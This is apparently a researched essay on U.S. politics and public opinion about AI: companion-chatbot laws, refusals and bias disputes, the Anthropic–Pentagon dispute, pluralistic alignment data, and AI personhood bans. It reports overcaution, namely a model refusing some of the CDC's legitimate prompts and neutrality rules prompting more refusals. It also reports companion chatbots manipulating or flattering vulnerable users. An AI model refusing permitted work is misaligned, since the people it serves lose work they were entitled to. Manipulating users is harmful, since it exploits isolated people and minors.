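Young Americans' views on AI partners differ by income, a divide neither party has taken up. Among single adults under 40 earning less than $40,000, 64% opposed an AI partner or felt uncomfortable with the idea, compared with more than 80% of those earning $100,000 or more. Poorer young adults were more open to an AI partner even though they worried more about AI in general. Nearly a third of the institute's respondents had mixed feelings about AI friendship or weren't sure whether they would want it.

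### How legislators voted

MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that twelve states had enacted companion chatbot laws by mid-2026. They include conservative Idaho and Nebraska as well as liberal Oregon and Washington. The main votes in California, Washington and New York were lopsided.

| Bill | Lower house | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 (2025) | 59–1 | 33–3 |
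| California SB 1119, "Adam's Law" (2026) | 64–4 | 39–0 |
| Washington HB 2225 (2026) | 74–21 | 43–5 |
| New York S 9051-B (2026) | Unanimous | Unanimous |

California's first law on companion chatbots requires operators to follow a protocol when users express suicidal thoughts, keep sexual content away from minors and remind minors that they are talking to an AI. *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, calls support for the law bipartisan, but it was less so when the Senate first voted in June 2025. Only one of the ten Republican senators supported the bill, five opposed it and four didn't vote, according to the names in the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025). LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025) lists seven sponsors, all Democrats, and shows that 20 members of the Assembly were absent for the final vote.

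By September of that year at least three Republicans had voted for it. In 2026 no California senator opposed Adam's Law, which holds companies liable if they don't take reasonable measures to prevent romantic role-play with minors, excessive flattery, and manipulation that isolates them from family and friends. *A Victory for Children*, also from Padilla's office, explains that the law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. California's senators moved closer together on companion chatbots in about a year, while the two parties in Congress moved apart on abortion over two decades.

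Calling Washington's House vote on companion chatbots "bipartisan" can hide how it split Republicans. Democrats held 59 of the 98 seats, so at least 15 Republicans must have voted for the final bill. But FastDemocracy's *HB 2225* (2026) lists nearly every Democrat as voting yes, so almost all of the 21 votes against came from Republicans.

New York provides the best comparison, because the same legislators voted on several AI bills in one session. They passed the bill on companion chatbots for children unanimously, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) and Pluribus News' *New York lawmakers expand chatbot protections for kids*. A bill requiring companies to report AI's effect on hiring passed by 102 to 38 in the Assembly and 38 to 22 in the Senate, and a ban on using shoppers' personal data to set individual prices passed by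 100 to 42 and 39 to 21, according to O'Donnell Solutions' *2026 End-of-Session Legislative Summary* (2026). The votes on the hiring and pricing bills were close to the parties' shares of the seats, so those bills divided legislators along familiar lines.

In Washington, D.C., too, the main disagreement has not been between the parties. The Trump administration wants Congress to override many state AI laws but asked it to spare those that protect children. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously advanced the GUARD Act, a federal chatbot bill. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that the House overwhelmingly passed its own package on children's online safety in June, but that several senators called it "toothless".

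The remaining disputes are mostly between companies and campaigners. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found that most of a group of similar bills exempted chatbots built into another service, which could spare Google and Meta, and that Google had backed at least three of the bills. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State complained that a ban on first-person pronouns would stop a shopping assistant from saying "I found three options for you". The version New York passed has no such ban. It does prohibit flattery, but an analyst quoted in Levy (2026), *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, doubts that anyone can say where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends".

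Bereaved parents, child-safety groups and technology companies all took part in these debates, while users mostly appeared as victims. People who are content with a companion have little reason to testify, and they have no association or elected leaders to tell a panel what they want. They can still act together. When Replika's maker stopped its chatbot from taking part in erotic role-play in February 2023, users protested so strongly that the company restored the feature the next month for existing customers.

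### Isolated adults

One respondent to the Elon survey described living in isolation because of poor health and wrote, "I do rely on AI to fulfill my social needs." Suppose this respondent is a 70-year-old woman. A family-values group would tell her that she needs people, and she may well agree but still have nobody to call. A child-safety group would have no reason to consider her situation.

It is hard to know how many people are like her. Rainie and Husser found that 29% of companion users with the least active social lives used AI when lonely, compared with 15% of the most sociable. The survey doesn't show whether the chatbot eases their isolation or deepens it. Only 114 of the 1,000 users were 65 or older, the tables have no breakdown by disability, and an online survey excludes older people who never go online.

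State law gives a housebound woman little protection from a companion chatbot's design. Washington's law makes operators remind adults every three hours that the chatbot is not human, and refer suicidal users to crisis services. It also bars chatbots from feigning loneliness or guilt when a minor tries to leave, but a company could still have its chatbot beg an adult like her to stay. An earlier New York law similarly requires reminders and a suicide protocol, although the New York State Senate acknowledges that vulnerable people of all ages use companion chatbots.

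Extending the children's rules to adults would help some people and hurt others. In the press release on California's first law, the bioethicist Jodi Halpern warned of reports of serious harm and deaths among elderly people with cognitive impairment. A man with early dementia may forget within minutes that his friend isn't human, or be upset each time he is reminded. The woman who can't leave her apartment knows she is talking to a chatbot. If the state forbade chatbots to express affection, it might protect the man from a delusion but take away the part of the woman's evening she most looks forward to.

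She may see even the widely supported suicide rules differently. Another person told the Elon center that AI was a place to vent suicidal feelings "without fear of judgment or action". Megan Garcia has good reason to want action, but if chatbots answer every such confession with a hotline number, some adults may stop confiding in them. Nobody has shown whether stopping would make those adults safer.

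An existing group for older or disabled people could take this up. AARP, the largest American organization for older people, joined the coalition for New York's ban on individual pricing. The disability movement has a settled position on who should decide, expressed in its slogan "nothing about us without us", but not on whether a chatbot should say "I love you". A convener could ask such groups to help find panelists, who would need to include both users who know what the chatbot is and people who care for users who don't.

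### Which questions have settled answers

The answers are much more settled for children than for adults.

| May the chatbot | With minors | With adults |
|---|---|---|
| Simulate sex? | Settled: no | Unsettled |
| Encourage attachment or romance? | Close to settled: no, though the wording is in dispute | Unsettled |
| Claim feelings? | New York says no; Washington bars claims to be human, and feigned distress when a minor tries to leave | Unsettled, though several states require disclosure |
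| Imitate the dead? | Unsettled; New York's rules probably rule it out | Unsettled |

Legislators and the organizations that campaign for parents have settled on answers for minors. Teenagers, who cannot vote and did not choose those organizations, may not agree. Under New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), if a user is known to be a minor, a chatbot may not suggest that it is a living person or has a relationship with the user. It also may not use personal information that the user shared more than twelve hours earlier. The law would probably forbid a chatbot from letting a 15-year-old hear something like her late father's voice. A grief counselor might approve of the ban or regret it, and the girl might change her mind after a week.

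Disclosure is the closest thing to a settled answer for adult users. Washington's law lets a chatbot tell a widower that it loves him, provided it also tells him that it isn't human. Free-speech groups have a settled view on whether the state may forbid a chatbot to say such things, and the Institute for Family Studies has a view on how such romances affect marriage. Neither can tell a panel what the people who hear these words every night want, because nobody has organized those people and many of them are still deciding what they want.

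## What models refuse and the dispute over free speech

Free-speech groups have a settled view on whether the state may silence a chatbot, but a chatbot can also stay silent without any law. A refusal is a model's declining to do or say what someone asked. People use the word for three things that have little in common:

- Refusing dangerous help. A model won't explain how to grow a deadly virus or break into a hospital's network.
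- Refusing offensive or political content. A model won't write a joke about an ethnic group or say which candidate deserves to win.
- Refusing a customer's intended use. A company won't let a buyer use its model for some purpose, such as watching a whole population, even if the model could do the work.

A chatbot that helps someone do something dangerous can contribute to the deaths of people who have never used one, whereas an offensive joke mostly affects whoever reads it. AI companies usually set limits on a customer's use in a contract, so the model itself may never refuse anything.

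### Dangerous help

No prominent American politician campaigns against chatbots refusing to explain how to make nerve gas. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) surveyed about 1,800 people in Germany and 1,750 in the United States on what AI moderation should try to achieve. Accuracy and safety had the most support in both countries, ahead of goals such as reducing bias.

People disagree more about borderline requests, where their jobs probably matter more than their political party. A nurse checking a chart may ask what dose of a painkiller is fatal, and a man in despair may type the same words. Rules that are sensible for the general public can also get in the way of specialists' work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. According to the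 U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission.

Users dislike refusals whatever their reason for asking. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), 480 people rated 3,840 pairs of requests and responses. They rated flat refusals far below full compliance, and refusals with an explanation only somewhat higher than flat ones. Among responses that withheld something, they gave the highest ratings to those that offered general information without the usable details. Users' actual motives made almost no difference to their ratings.

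The study also asked participants which kinds of request a chatbot should refuse in general. It was right to ask this separately, because people can support a rule and still resent it when it stops them. A convener who collects complaints about refusals will learn a lot about resentment, but should also ask whether people support the rule.

### The inheritance from social media

The strongest argument for absorption concerns offensive and political content, where AI companies inherited social media's fight over content moderation, or which posts to remove, hide or label. Andrew Hall, the political scientist whose prediction about unemployment Saunders borrowed, recounts that fight in *AI's Political Architecture*. Many on the left said the platforms' algorithms favored right-wing content, while many on the right said their rules censored conservatives, especially when the platforms banned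 Trump in early 2021. Meta later cut back its fact-checking, and some platforms openly took sides, with Bluesky serving progressives and Truth Social serving Trump's supporters.

Ordinary voters had also split along party lines. In an experiment published in 2023, Ruth Appel, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts showed Americans false headlines. Even when Republicans agreed that a headline was false, they were half as likely as Democrats to want it removed and more than twice as likely to call its removal censorship.

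People who believe that liberal companies silenced conservatives on social media can apply the same explanation when a chatbot declines to praise a conservative. The companies that make chatbots are in the same industry as the social media companies, and often in the same city. Politicians, advocacy groups and lawyers also had experience making the complaint, so a dispute over chatbots could start without new organizations.

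In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," he said that day, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025). The order gives three examples of what it objects to. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings in its pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for people of other races. A third insisted that nobody should "misgender" another person even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Only the second example is a refusal, and the order is mostly about what models say when they answer.

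It is also much milder than the speech. It applies only to language models that federal agencies buy, and it says the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market. Agencies may buy only models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, but a vendor can meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. A model may still give partisan answers if the user asks for them.

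A demand for neutrality can produce more refusals. From 1949 to 1987, the Fairness Doctrine required American broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Hall notes that many people believe broadcasters responded by avoiding controversy. A company that wants to keep a federal contract might likewise decide it is safest for its model to refuse questions about abortion. That would satisfy few of the people who complained about refusals.

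### Who sees a slant

Researchers usually measure a model's politics by giving it a quiz, but Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Hall had people judge the models' answers. They asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions on subjects such as transgender rights, school vouchers and the death penalty. They then showed the answers in pairs to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 judgments of which way the answers leaned.

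Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that people thought nearly all the models leaned left on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a weaker one in the models of seven of them. People perceived a slant four times as strong in OpenAI's models as in Google's, which on average they could not reliably tell from neutral. Models from Elon Musk's xAI, which advertises its lack of bias, had the second-strongest perceived slant, after OpenAI's.

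The researchers reran the study with the main models available in late summer 2025. This time people rated Musk's Grok as the furthest left, and Google's Gemini was the only major model they did not see as noticeably left-leaning. Hall reports results by party for five models, and Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of them.

Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest ratings to answers without a slant, although each party rated answers slanted its own way more highly than the other party did. People tend to call an answer fair when they agree with it, so "unslanted" may partly mean "good". In a second test, which partly avoids this problem, the models were told to be neutral. Their answers expressed more ambivalence, and people found them less biased and better. Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models.

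None of this establishes that the models are biased, because the study measures perception and a true statement can sound partisan. The researchers tried to limit that problem by choosing questions that are mainly about values. Hall accepts that a company may sometimes need to stand by a fact or principle that people perceive as slanted.

The form of a question can matter as much as the model. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* reexamines a Washington Post test that limited ChatGPT to 30 words and gave it other style instructions. ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments 62% of the time without the word limit and 34% of the time without any of the instructions. A model with room for only one argument has to leave out the other side, which a slightly longer answer can mention.

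### Where the comparison with social media fails

A chatbot that refuses to write a joke denies the user help with writing, but it doesn't take away his audience, as a platform does when it deletes his post. He can still write the joke himself and post it wherever he likes. Hall makes the related point that AI companies are closer to authors than curators, and authors generally get to choose what they write.

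A defender of the analogy can answer that listeners matter too. Hall and his coauthors estimate that one in five Americans already ask ChatGPT about politics. If three or four models answer most such questions and all avoid the same subject, many people will hear less about it, even though nobody has deleted anything. This worry is serious, but it applies much more to refusals to give information or arguments than to a refusal to be rude.

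A chat is also private. Someone who wants a racist post taken down may be thinking of the people who will see it, but nobody else sees a joke that a chatbot writes for one user. That probably makes chatbot output less contentious until someone shares a screenshot. The altered Founding Fathers in Trump's order match pictures by Google's Gemini that users posted online in February 2024. Politicians argue about the few conversations that become public, which are an unusual sample of what people do with chatbots.

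The same person can also want opposite things from the same model. Suppose a novelist is writing about a lynching in 1920s Georgia. She wants the model to give the sheriff the slurs he would have used, and she is furious when it writes "a hateful slur" instead. When her son uses it for his history homework, she wants it to hold back. At her day job at a bank, she wants the customer-service chatbot to refuse to discuss politics at all. Her view of free speech is the same in all three cases, but if a pollster asked her whether AI should produce offensive content, she would have to give one answer for all of them.

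User settings could give her most of what she wants, because a model can answer each user differently, whereas a platform has to decide whether a post stays up for everybody. Hall likes the idea of models with different political outlooks because no company would dictate values to everyone, but he worries that people would choose models that confirm what they already believe. A panel could leave many such choices to users and spend its time on the default settings, since most people never change them.

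So the existing dispute over free speech has carried over to the public debate about refusals, in which companies set defaults and politicians collect embarrassing examples. It is less useful for deciding what a model should do for the novelist.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Limits on a customer's use are a harder case because the customer may be a government with an army. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The rules for the department's use of Claude allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. These rules were only contract terms, since Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping it.

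That autumn the department asked for a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons without people, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. The department argued that a supplier should have no veto over lawful military decisions. Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, told the court that Anthropic's leaders had wanted the department to call them in real time whenever it needed an exception.

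On February 27, 2026, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using technology from Anthropic, which he called a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress had created for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. He also barred defense contractors from any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

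Hegseth relied on two laws, which sent the dispute to two courts. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one designation, holding that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that the department had kept negotiating with the alleged saboteur, and that Michael wrote "we are very close here" the day after the formal designation. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and took seriously the danger that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation. Lin had found it undisputed that Anthropic could not shut down a model once the department was running it.

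In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists the case as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has overturned three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

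The judges split only partly along party lines. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that Trump appointed both judges in the appeals court's majority. Joe Biden appointed Lin. But George H. W. Bush appointed the dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson.

Outside groups divided even less neatly. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE, 2026) filed a brief supporting Anthropic with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and the libertarian Cato Institute. The American Civil Liberties Union, Catholic theologians, retired senior officers and the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation also filed briefs on Anthropic's side. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, criticized Lin's ruling. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) grants that a company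 may criticize the government and decline its business, but he objects to a vendor supplying something the military depends on while keeping control over its lawful uses.

### What the polls found

Three pollsters asked Americans about the dispute within about two weeks. Morning Consult interviewed 1,976 adults on February 25, two days before Trump's order, for ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). YouGov (2026) polled Americans for the Economist from March 6 to 9. Change Research surveyed 1,541 registered voters from March 8 to 12 for *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), and its main question named Hegseth. The last column shows the formula for two equal groups applied to each result.

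| Answer | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Variance explained by party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human should always make the final decision to use lethal force | ITIF | 81% | 81% | 0% |
| Companies have a responsibility to limit how their products are used, even if the government disagrees | ITIF | 73% | 65% | 0.7% |
| Companies may restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons | ITIF | 58% | 43% | 2% |
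| Companies may restrict how the military uses their AI | YouGov | 64% | 24% | 16% |
| Sides with Anthropic over Hegseth | Change Research | 78% | 14% | 41% |

Democrats and Republicans gave identical answers on whether a person should make the decision to kill, one of the two things Anthropic was trying to protect. But they were almost as divided over the dispute between Anthropic and Hegseth as they had been over whether Harris would regulate AI better than Trump.

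The polls in the table asked different questions, so they can't be read as a trend. ITIF's question mentioned surveillance and autonomous weapons, which most people dislike, while YouGov's apparently mentioned only military use. Still, the party gap was small before Trump and Hegseth attacked Anthropic and large afterwards, and it was largest in the question that named a politician, which is the pattern a party cue would produce. In Change Research's poll, Republicans backed Hegseth by 62% to 14%, while independents sided with Anthropic by 60% to 17%. The Republican result is hard to reconcile with the pollster's claim that support for Anthropic "holds across party lines".

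In ITIF's poll, 56% of respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute, and 30% were unsure what they thought of supply chain designations. By May, Axios found almost no party gap in Anthropic's reputation. Perhaps many Republicans who had sided with Hegseth were supporting him more than condemning the company.

### Which old divide does it fit?

The parties reversed their usual positions in this dispute between government and business. Republicans tend to defend a company's freedom to run its affairs, but here most of them wanted the company to give way. In ITIF's poll, 54% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats supported using emergency laws to force AI companies to comply.

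The dispute also resembles the one over businesses that refuse customers for reasons of conscience. In 2023 the Supreme Court's six conservative justices held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding sites for same-sex couples, and the three liberals dissented. Someone who supports that ruling might, by the same reasoning, sympathize with a company that won't do certain work for the army. But in the comments that Change Research collected from Trump voters, people mostly sympathized with the customer. One Republican compared Anthropic to a fork maker that forbids people to eat right-handed.

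Two other existing divides, over weapons and privacy, match the direction of the party split over Anthropic and Hegseth but can't explain its size. Hawks and doves have long argued over weapons, and in ITIF's polling, 35% of Republicans but only 16% of Democrats said the country should develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons. On privacy, 63% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans called AI-powered mass surveillance too dangerous. Yet party explains only about 5% of the variance in answers about weapons and 3% in those about surveillance, compared with 41% in those about Anthropic and Hegseth.

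This dispute best matches the divide between the president's supporters and his opponents. That divide is real and organized, but a panel can learn very little from it about when a company should limit what a customer does. The same voters could plausibly swap sides if a Democratic president demanded that a conservative company drop its restrictions, so a convener should ask about the uses and leave out the names. She has some freedom to do this because ITIF found that an independent scientific or ethics board was the most trusted body for such decisions, though only 22% chose it and 25% didn't know whom to trust.

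### Do groups want different answers?

Polls about refusals and companies are indirect evidence. Researchers have also shown people actual answers from models, or asked them to write the rules.

The best-known early dataset of this kind is PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published in 2024. They recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and scored the replies. Groups differed partly in the topics they raised. Women and non-binary participants talked about gender and LGBTQ+ identity more often than men did, and people almost everywhere else asked about abortion less often than Americans did. These are tendencies, and people within each group varied. PRISM links every score to an individual, so researchers can check whether people with the same background agree before treating them as a bloc.

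In 2023, Lora Aroyo and colleagues released DICES, a dataset of judgments about the safety of chatbot conversations. Most safety datasets collect a few judgments of each conversation and keep only the majority's, but DICES keeps them all. In one part, 123 Americans each judged the same 350 conversations between people and a chatbot. In the other, 173 raters from the United States and India judged 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 raters judging each one. Christopher Homan and colleagues analyzed the ratings and found that ethnicity and gender mattered most in combination. For example, the ratings of South Asian and East Asian women differed from what the separate results for women and for Asians would have predicted.

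Anthropic tried a more direct method in 2023 with its Collective Constitutional AI project. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals, casting about 38,000 votes on 1,127 statements. Anthropic then trained a model on the result. The software sorted participants by their votes alone and found two opinion groups. The groups agreed on most statements but disagreed over whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights, a long-standing political dispute. The method would have missed a demographic group whose members were split between the two.

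OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports similar agreement among more than 1,000 people around the world whom the company asked how its models should behave. They largely agreed with its Model Spec, the document that sets out the behavior it wants, and OpenAI made some changes where they didn't. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI both wrote the rules and ran the test. The prompts also came from the Spec's own principles, so participants had little chance to raise a subject the Spec had overlooked.

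*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports 27,375 ratings of models' answers by 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Conservatives rated the answers 27.9% more sensitive than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 58% more sensitive than white participants did. People in their fifties rated them 40.6% less helpful than the youngest participants did, and men rated them 18% less toxic than women did.

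These differences are smaller than they sound if the percentages refer to odds, as they normally do in this kind of statistical model. If half of the liberals gave an answer a high score for sensitivity, about 56% of otherwise similar conservatives would do the same. If half of the white participants did, the figure for Black participants would be about 61%. With two groups of equal size, politics would explain about 0.4% of the variance and race about 1%, so nearly all the disagreement would be within the groups.

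Conservatives gave the answers higher ratings for sensitivity, which is not what one would expect if they strongly disliked chatbots. The ratings could mean that they were satisfied or that they found the answers too sensitive, because a person who calls an answer sensitive may still have wanted a blunter one.

### What a small difference can hide

Small average differences are reassuring about large groups, but they can hide disagreement from a small one. Suppose a survey asks 1,000 people whether a chatbot should quote an ethnic slur in full when it explains a historical document. Twenty of them belong to the group the slur targets, and only two of those say yes, compared with half of the other 980. The overall result is 49.2% yes, and leaving out the 20 would raise it only to 50%.

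The share of variance explained has the same blind spot. When one group makes up a share w of the sample, the general formula is:

**share of variance explained = w(1 − w)(p1 − p2)² / [p(1 − p)]**

When w is one half, this is the formula used for the two parties. When w is 0.02, as with a group of 20 people in 1,000, a 40-point gap explains only about 1% of the variance, because knowing who belongs to the group doesn't help much in predicting the other 980 people's answers. The racial difference in sensitivity ratings would explain about the same share with two equal groups, even though the group of 20 is nearly unanimous and has the most at stake.

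Dividing people more finely doesn't solve the problem by itself. With two yeses out of 20, the true share in the group could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%, and splitting the 20 by age and sex would leave only a handful of people in each cell. Even DICES, which was designed to capture diversity, would have about four people in each cell if its 123 American raters were spread evenly over two genders, five ethnic groups and three age bands. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that broad averages can conceal real differences between groups, while fine divisions add sampling error and encourage researchers to make unsupported assumptions about a group's members. A model can match the public's overall spread of answers and still misrepresent particular groups.

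Researchers can interview more members of the small group, say 300 instead of 20, and then give each answer less weight in the total. This works only if they know in advance which group to look for, and only for questions they have thought to ask.

OpenAI ran into that second limit in a follow-up to its survey, in which participants scored criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could add their own. Participants didn't see each other's additions, so each addition was scored only by the person who wrote it. Suppose a woman who stammers writes that a voice assistant should never finish her sentences, and gives this a 10. The data don't show how many other participants would have agreed. On a panel, she could have shared her criterion with the others and asked whether they agreed.

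### Leaders ahead of users

Leaders have taken sides over political content in AI answers, but most users haven't followed them very far. Trump has made "woke AI" an issue in federal purchasing, but people in both parties think the models are slanted and give neutral answers the highest ratings. If a convener asked each party to nominate half of her panel, the parties would probably choose people for their views on "woke AI", and the discussion would start with the dispute over the Founding Fathers. She would do better to recruit people who have met refusals in different settings, such as the novelist, a history teacher and a parent, and who don't all vote the same way.

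The existing partisan divide may also spread to users, if Republicans and Democrats start paying for different chatbots because of what the chatbots will and won't say about politics. Hall imagines two possible markets, one where many models compete on ideology and one where a few large models try to look neutral. Social media has moved partway toward the first, as people have left platforms for others whose politics they preferred. American newspapers were also partisan in 1870, when almost 90% of the urban dailies that covered politics advertised their tie to a party.

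## The moral status of AI and religious divides

People can pay for a chatbot that shares their politics without believing it has a mind. If many people came to believe that chatbots have minds, they would start arguing about what anyone owes a chatbot. Religions have taught about souls and persons for thousands of years, so it seems this argument could easily follow existing religious divides.

### Consciousness, moral status and personhood

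A being is conscious if it has experiences, such as feeling pain or seeing red. It has moral status if its interests count morally for its own sake. It is a legal person if it can hold legal rights and duties. These are separate questions, though people often treat them as one. For example, a company is a legal person but has no feelings, and American law treats dogs as property although they can feel pain.

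AI could also combine them in unusual ways. *Artificial Persons* (2026), a work of political philosophy, considers AI systems that could cooperate with people on fair terms while having no inner life. According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), the researchers Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have argued that letting advanced AI systems own property and sign contracts could be useful. An AI with its own goals would then have something to lose if it broke the law, whether or not it felt anything. Someone else might believe that a chatbot suffers and want rules against tormenting it, without wanting it to own property.

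### What the public thinks

Americans answer these questions differently. Martínez and Winter (2021), in *Protecting sentient artificial intelligence*, asked 1,061 adults about nine groups, including AI that could feel pleasure and pain. Participants had to assume such AI existed. They rated from 0 to 100 how much the law should protect each group. They also said whether the group included at least some "persons" and whether it should ever be able to sue. The table gives the results for six groups.

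| Group | Desired protection | Includes some persons | Should be able to sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the country | 94 | 91% | 91% |
| The environment | 85 | 54% | 61% |
| Animals | 73 | 48% | 48% |
| Unions | 68 | 75% | 82% |
| Sentient AI | 50 | 33% | 35% |
| Corporations | 48 | 54% | 67% |

Participants wanted the law to protect animals far more than corporations, but were more willing to call corporations persons. They ranked sentient AI last of nine groups on personhood and the right to sue, even though they assumed it could suffer. They still wanted it to have about twice as much legal protection as they thought it had.

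Liberals were more likely than conservatives to grant sentient AI personhood and wanted more protection for it, but the two groups did not differ significantly on the right to sue. The gap on personhood is small. If a third of centrists would grant personhood, the study's estimate implies that about 40% of strong liberals and 27% of strong conservatives would too. Even in a country split evenly between strong liberals and strong conservatives, politics would explain only about 2% of the variance in answers.

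That survey predates ChatGPT. The Sentience Institute, a research group that studies how people's moral concern expands, has run its survey on AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) three times since 2021. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports the latest wave, a survey of 1,099 American adults in November and December 2024, with the sample matched to the census on age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income.

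| Question | Yes | No | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do sentient robots or AIs already exist? | 17% | 45% | 38% |
| Are they possible? | 35% | 25% | 40% |

About four in ten people in this table were not sure how to answer either question, compared with a third of Annenberg's respondents who didn't know whether the federal government or the states should lead on regulation.

People were much more decided about policy. Among those with an opinion, support for banning the development of sentient AI rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. But supporters could have had very different reasons. Some may fear that the AI would suffer, others may fear that it would threaten people, and others may think that only God should make minds.

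Experts are not much closer to agreement than the public. In 2024, Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public. The median researcher gave a 25% chance that AI with subjective experience would exist by 2034, and the median member of the public gave 30%. Caviola reports in *Will disagreement about AI rights lead to societal conflict* that people within both groups disagreed widely about what protection such systems should have. A panel of one researcher and one layperson would therefore not represent the range of views.

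A breakdown by religion would be the best test of absorption, but good ones are scarce. Pauketat and her colleagues provide some indirect evidence, because they gave their survey to a second sample of 1,510 people from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. This sample was more liberal and less religious, with 36% atheist, agnostic or of no religion, compared with 22% of the main sample. It showed less moral concern for AI than the main sample did, although it should have shown more if religion and conservatism made people indifferent to AI. Differences in politics, age, income, experience of AI and a few other traits explained only about 4% of the gap.

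This counts against the simple expectation that secular liberals will be more sympathetic to AI. It also suggests that Martínez and Winter, who recruited through Prolific, may have underestimated the wider public's sympathy. It doesn't show that religious people care more about AI, because the samples may differ in unmeasured ways.

### Laws against AI personhood

The case that debate over AI's moral status follows existing social divides rests more on lawmakers than on voters. No American court has recognized an AI system as a person, and four states have passed laws to prevent courts from doing so. According to AI Frontiers, lawmakers in twelve states have introduced such bills since 2022.

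The campaign began before ChatGPT existed. When Representative Tammy Nichols introduced Idaho's bill in early 2022, the public discussion was mostly about environmentalists and animal advocates, some of whom want rivers or chimpanzees to count as legal persons. The bill excluded nature, animals, inanimate objects and AI from legal personhood.

The same thing happened in Washington State. In November 2024, voters in the city of Everett gave the Snohomish River legal rights. Three months later, Representative Hunter Abell responded with a bill that would deny legal personhood to AI, along with weather and astronomical objects. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri use the same list of eleven exclusions, with definitions copied from Utah's law.

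| State | Status | Excluded along with AI | Reasons sponsors or supporters gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | Nature, animals, objects | The Creator, human dignity, legal confusion |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 | Nature, animals, objects | Fear of digital systems replacing human government |
| Utah | Law since 2024 | Nature, animals, objects | Clear definitions of a human person |
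| Tennessee | Law since April 2026 | Nothing else | God-created life, suicides linked to chatbots |
| Oklahoma | Passed the House, died in the Senate in May 2026 | Nature, animals, objects | Rights come from the Creator, accountability |
| Ohio | Not enacted as of September 2026 | Nothing else | Humans bear God's image |
| Kentucky | Announced in September 2026 | Nothing else | Criminal liability |

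Tennessee's ban became law on April 28 (FastDemocracy, *HB 849*), but Oklahoma's bill died on May 14 after reaching the Senate calendar (BillTrack50, *HB3546*).

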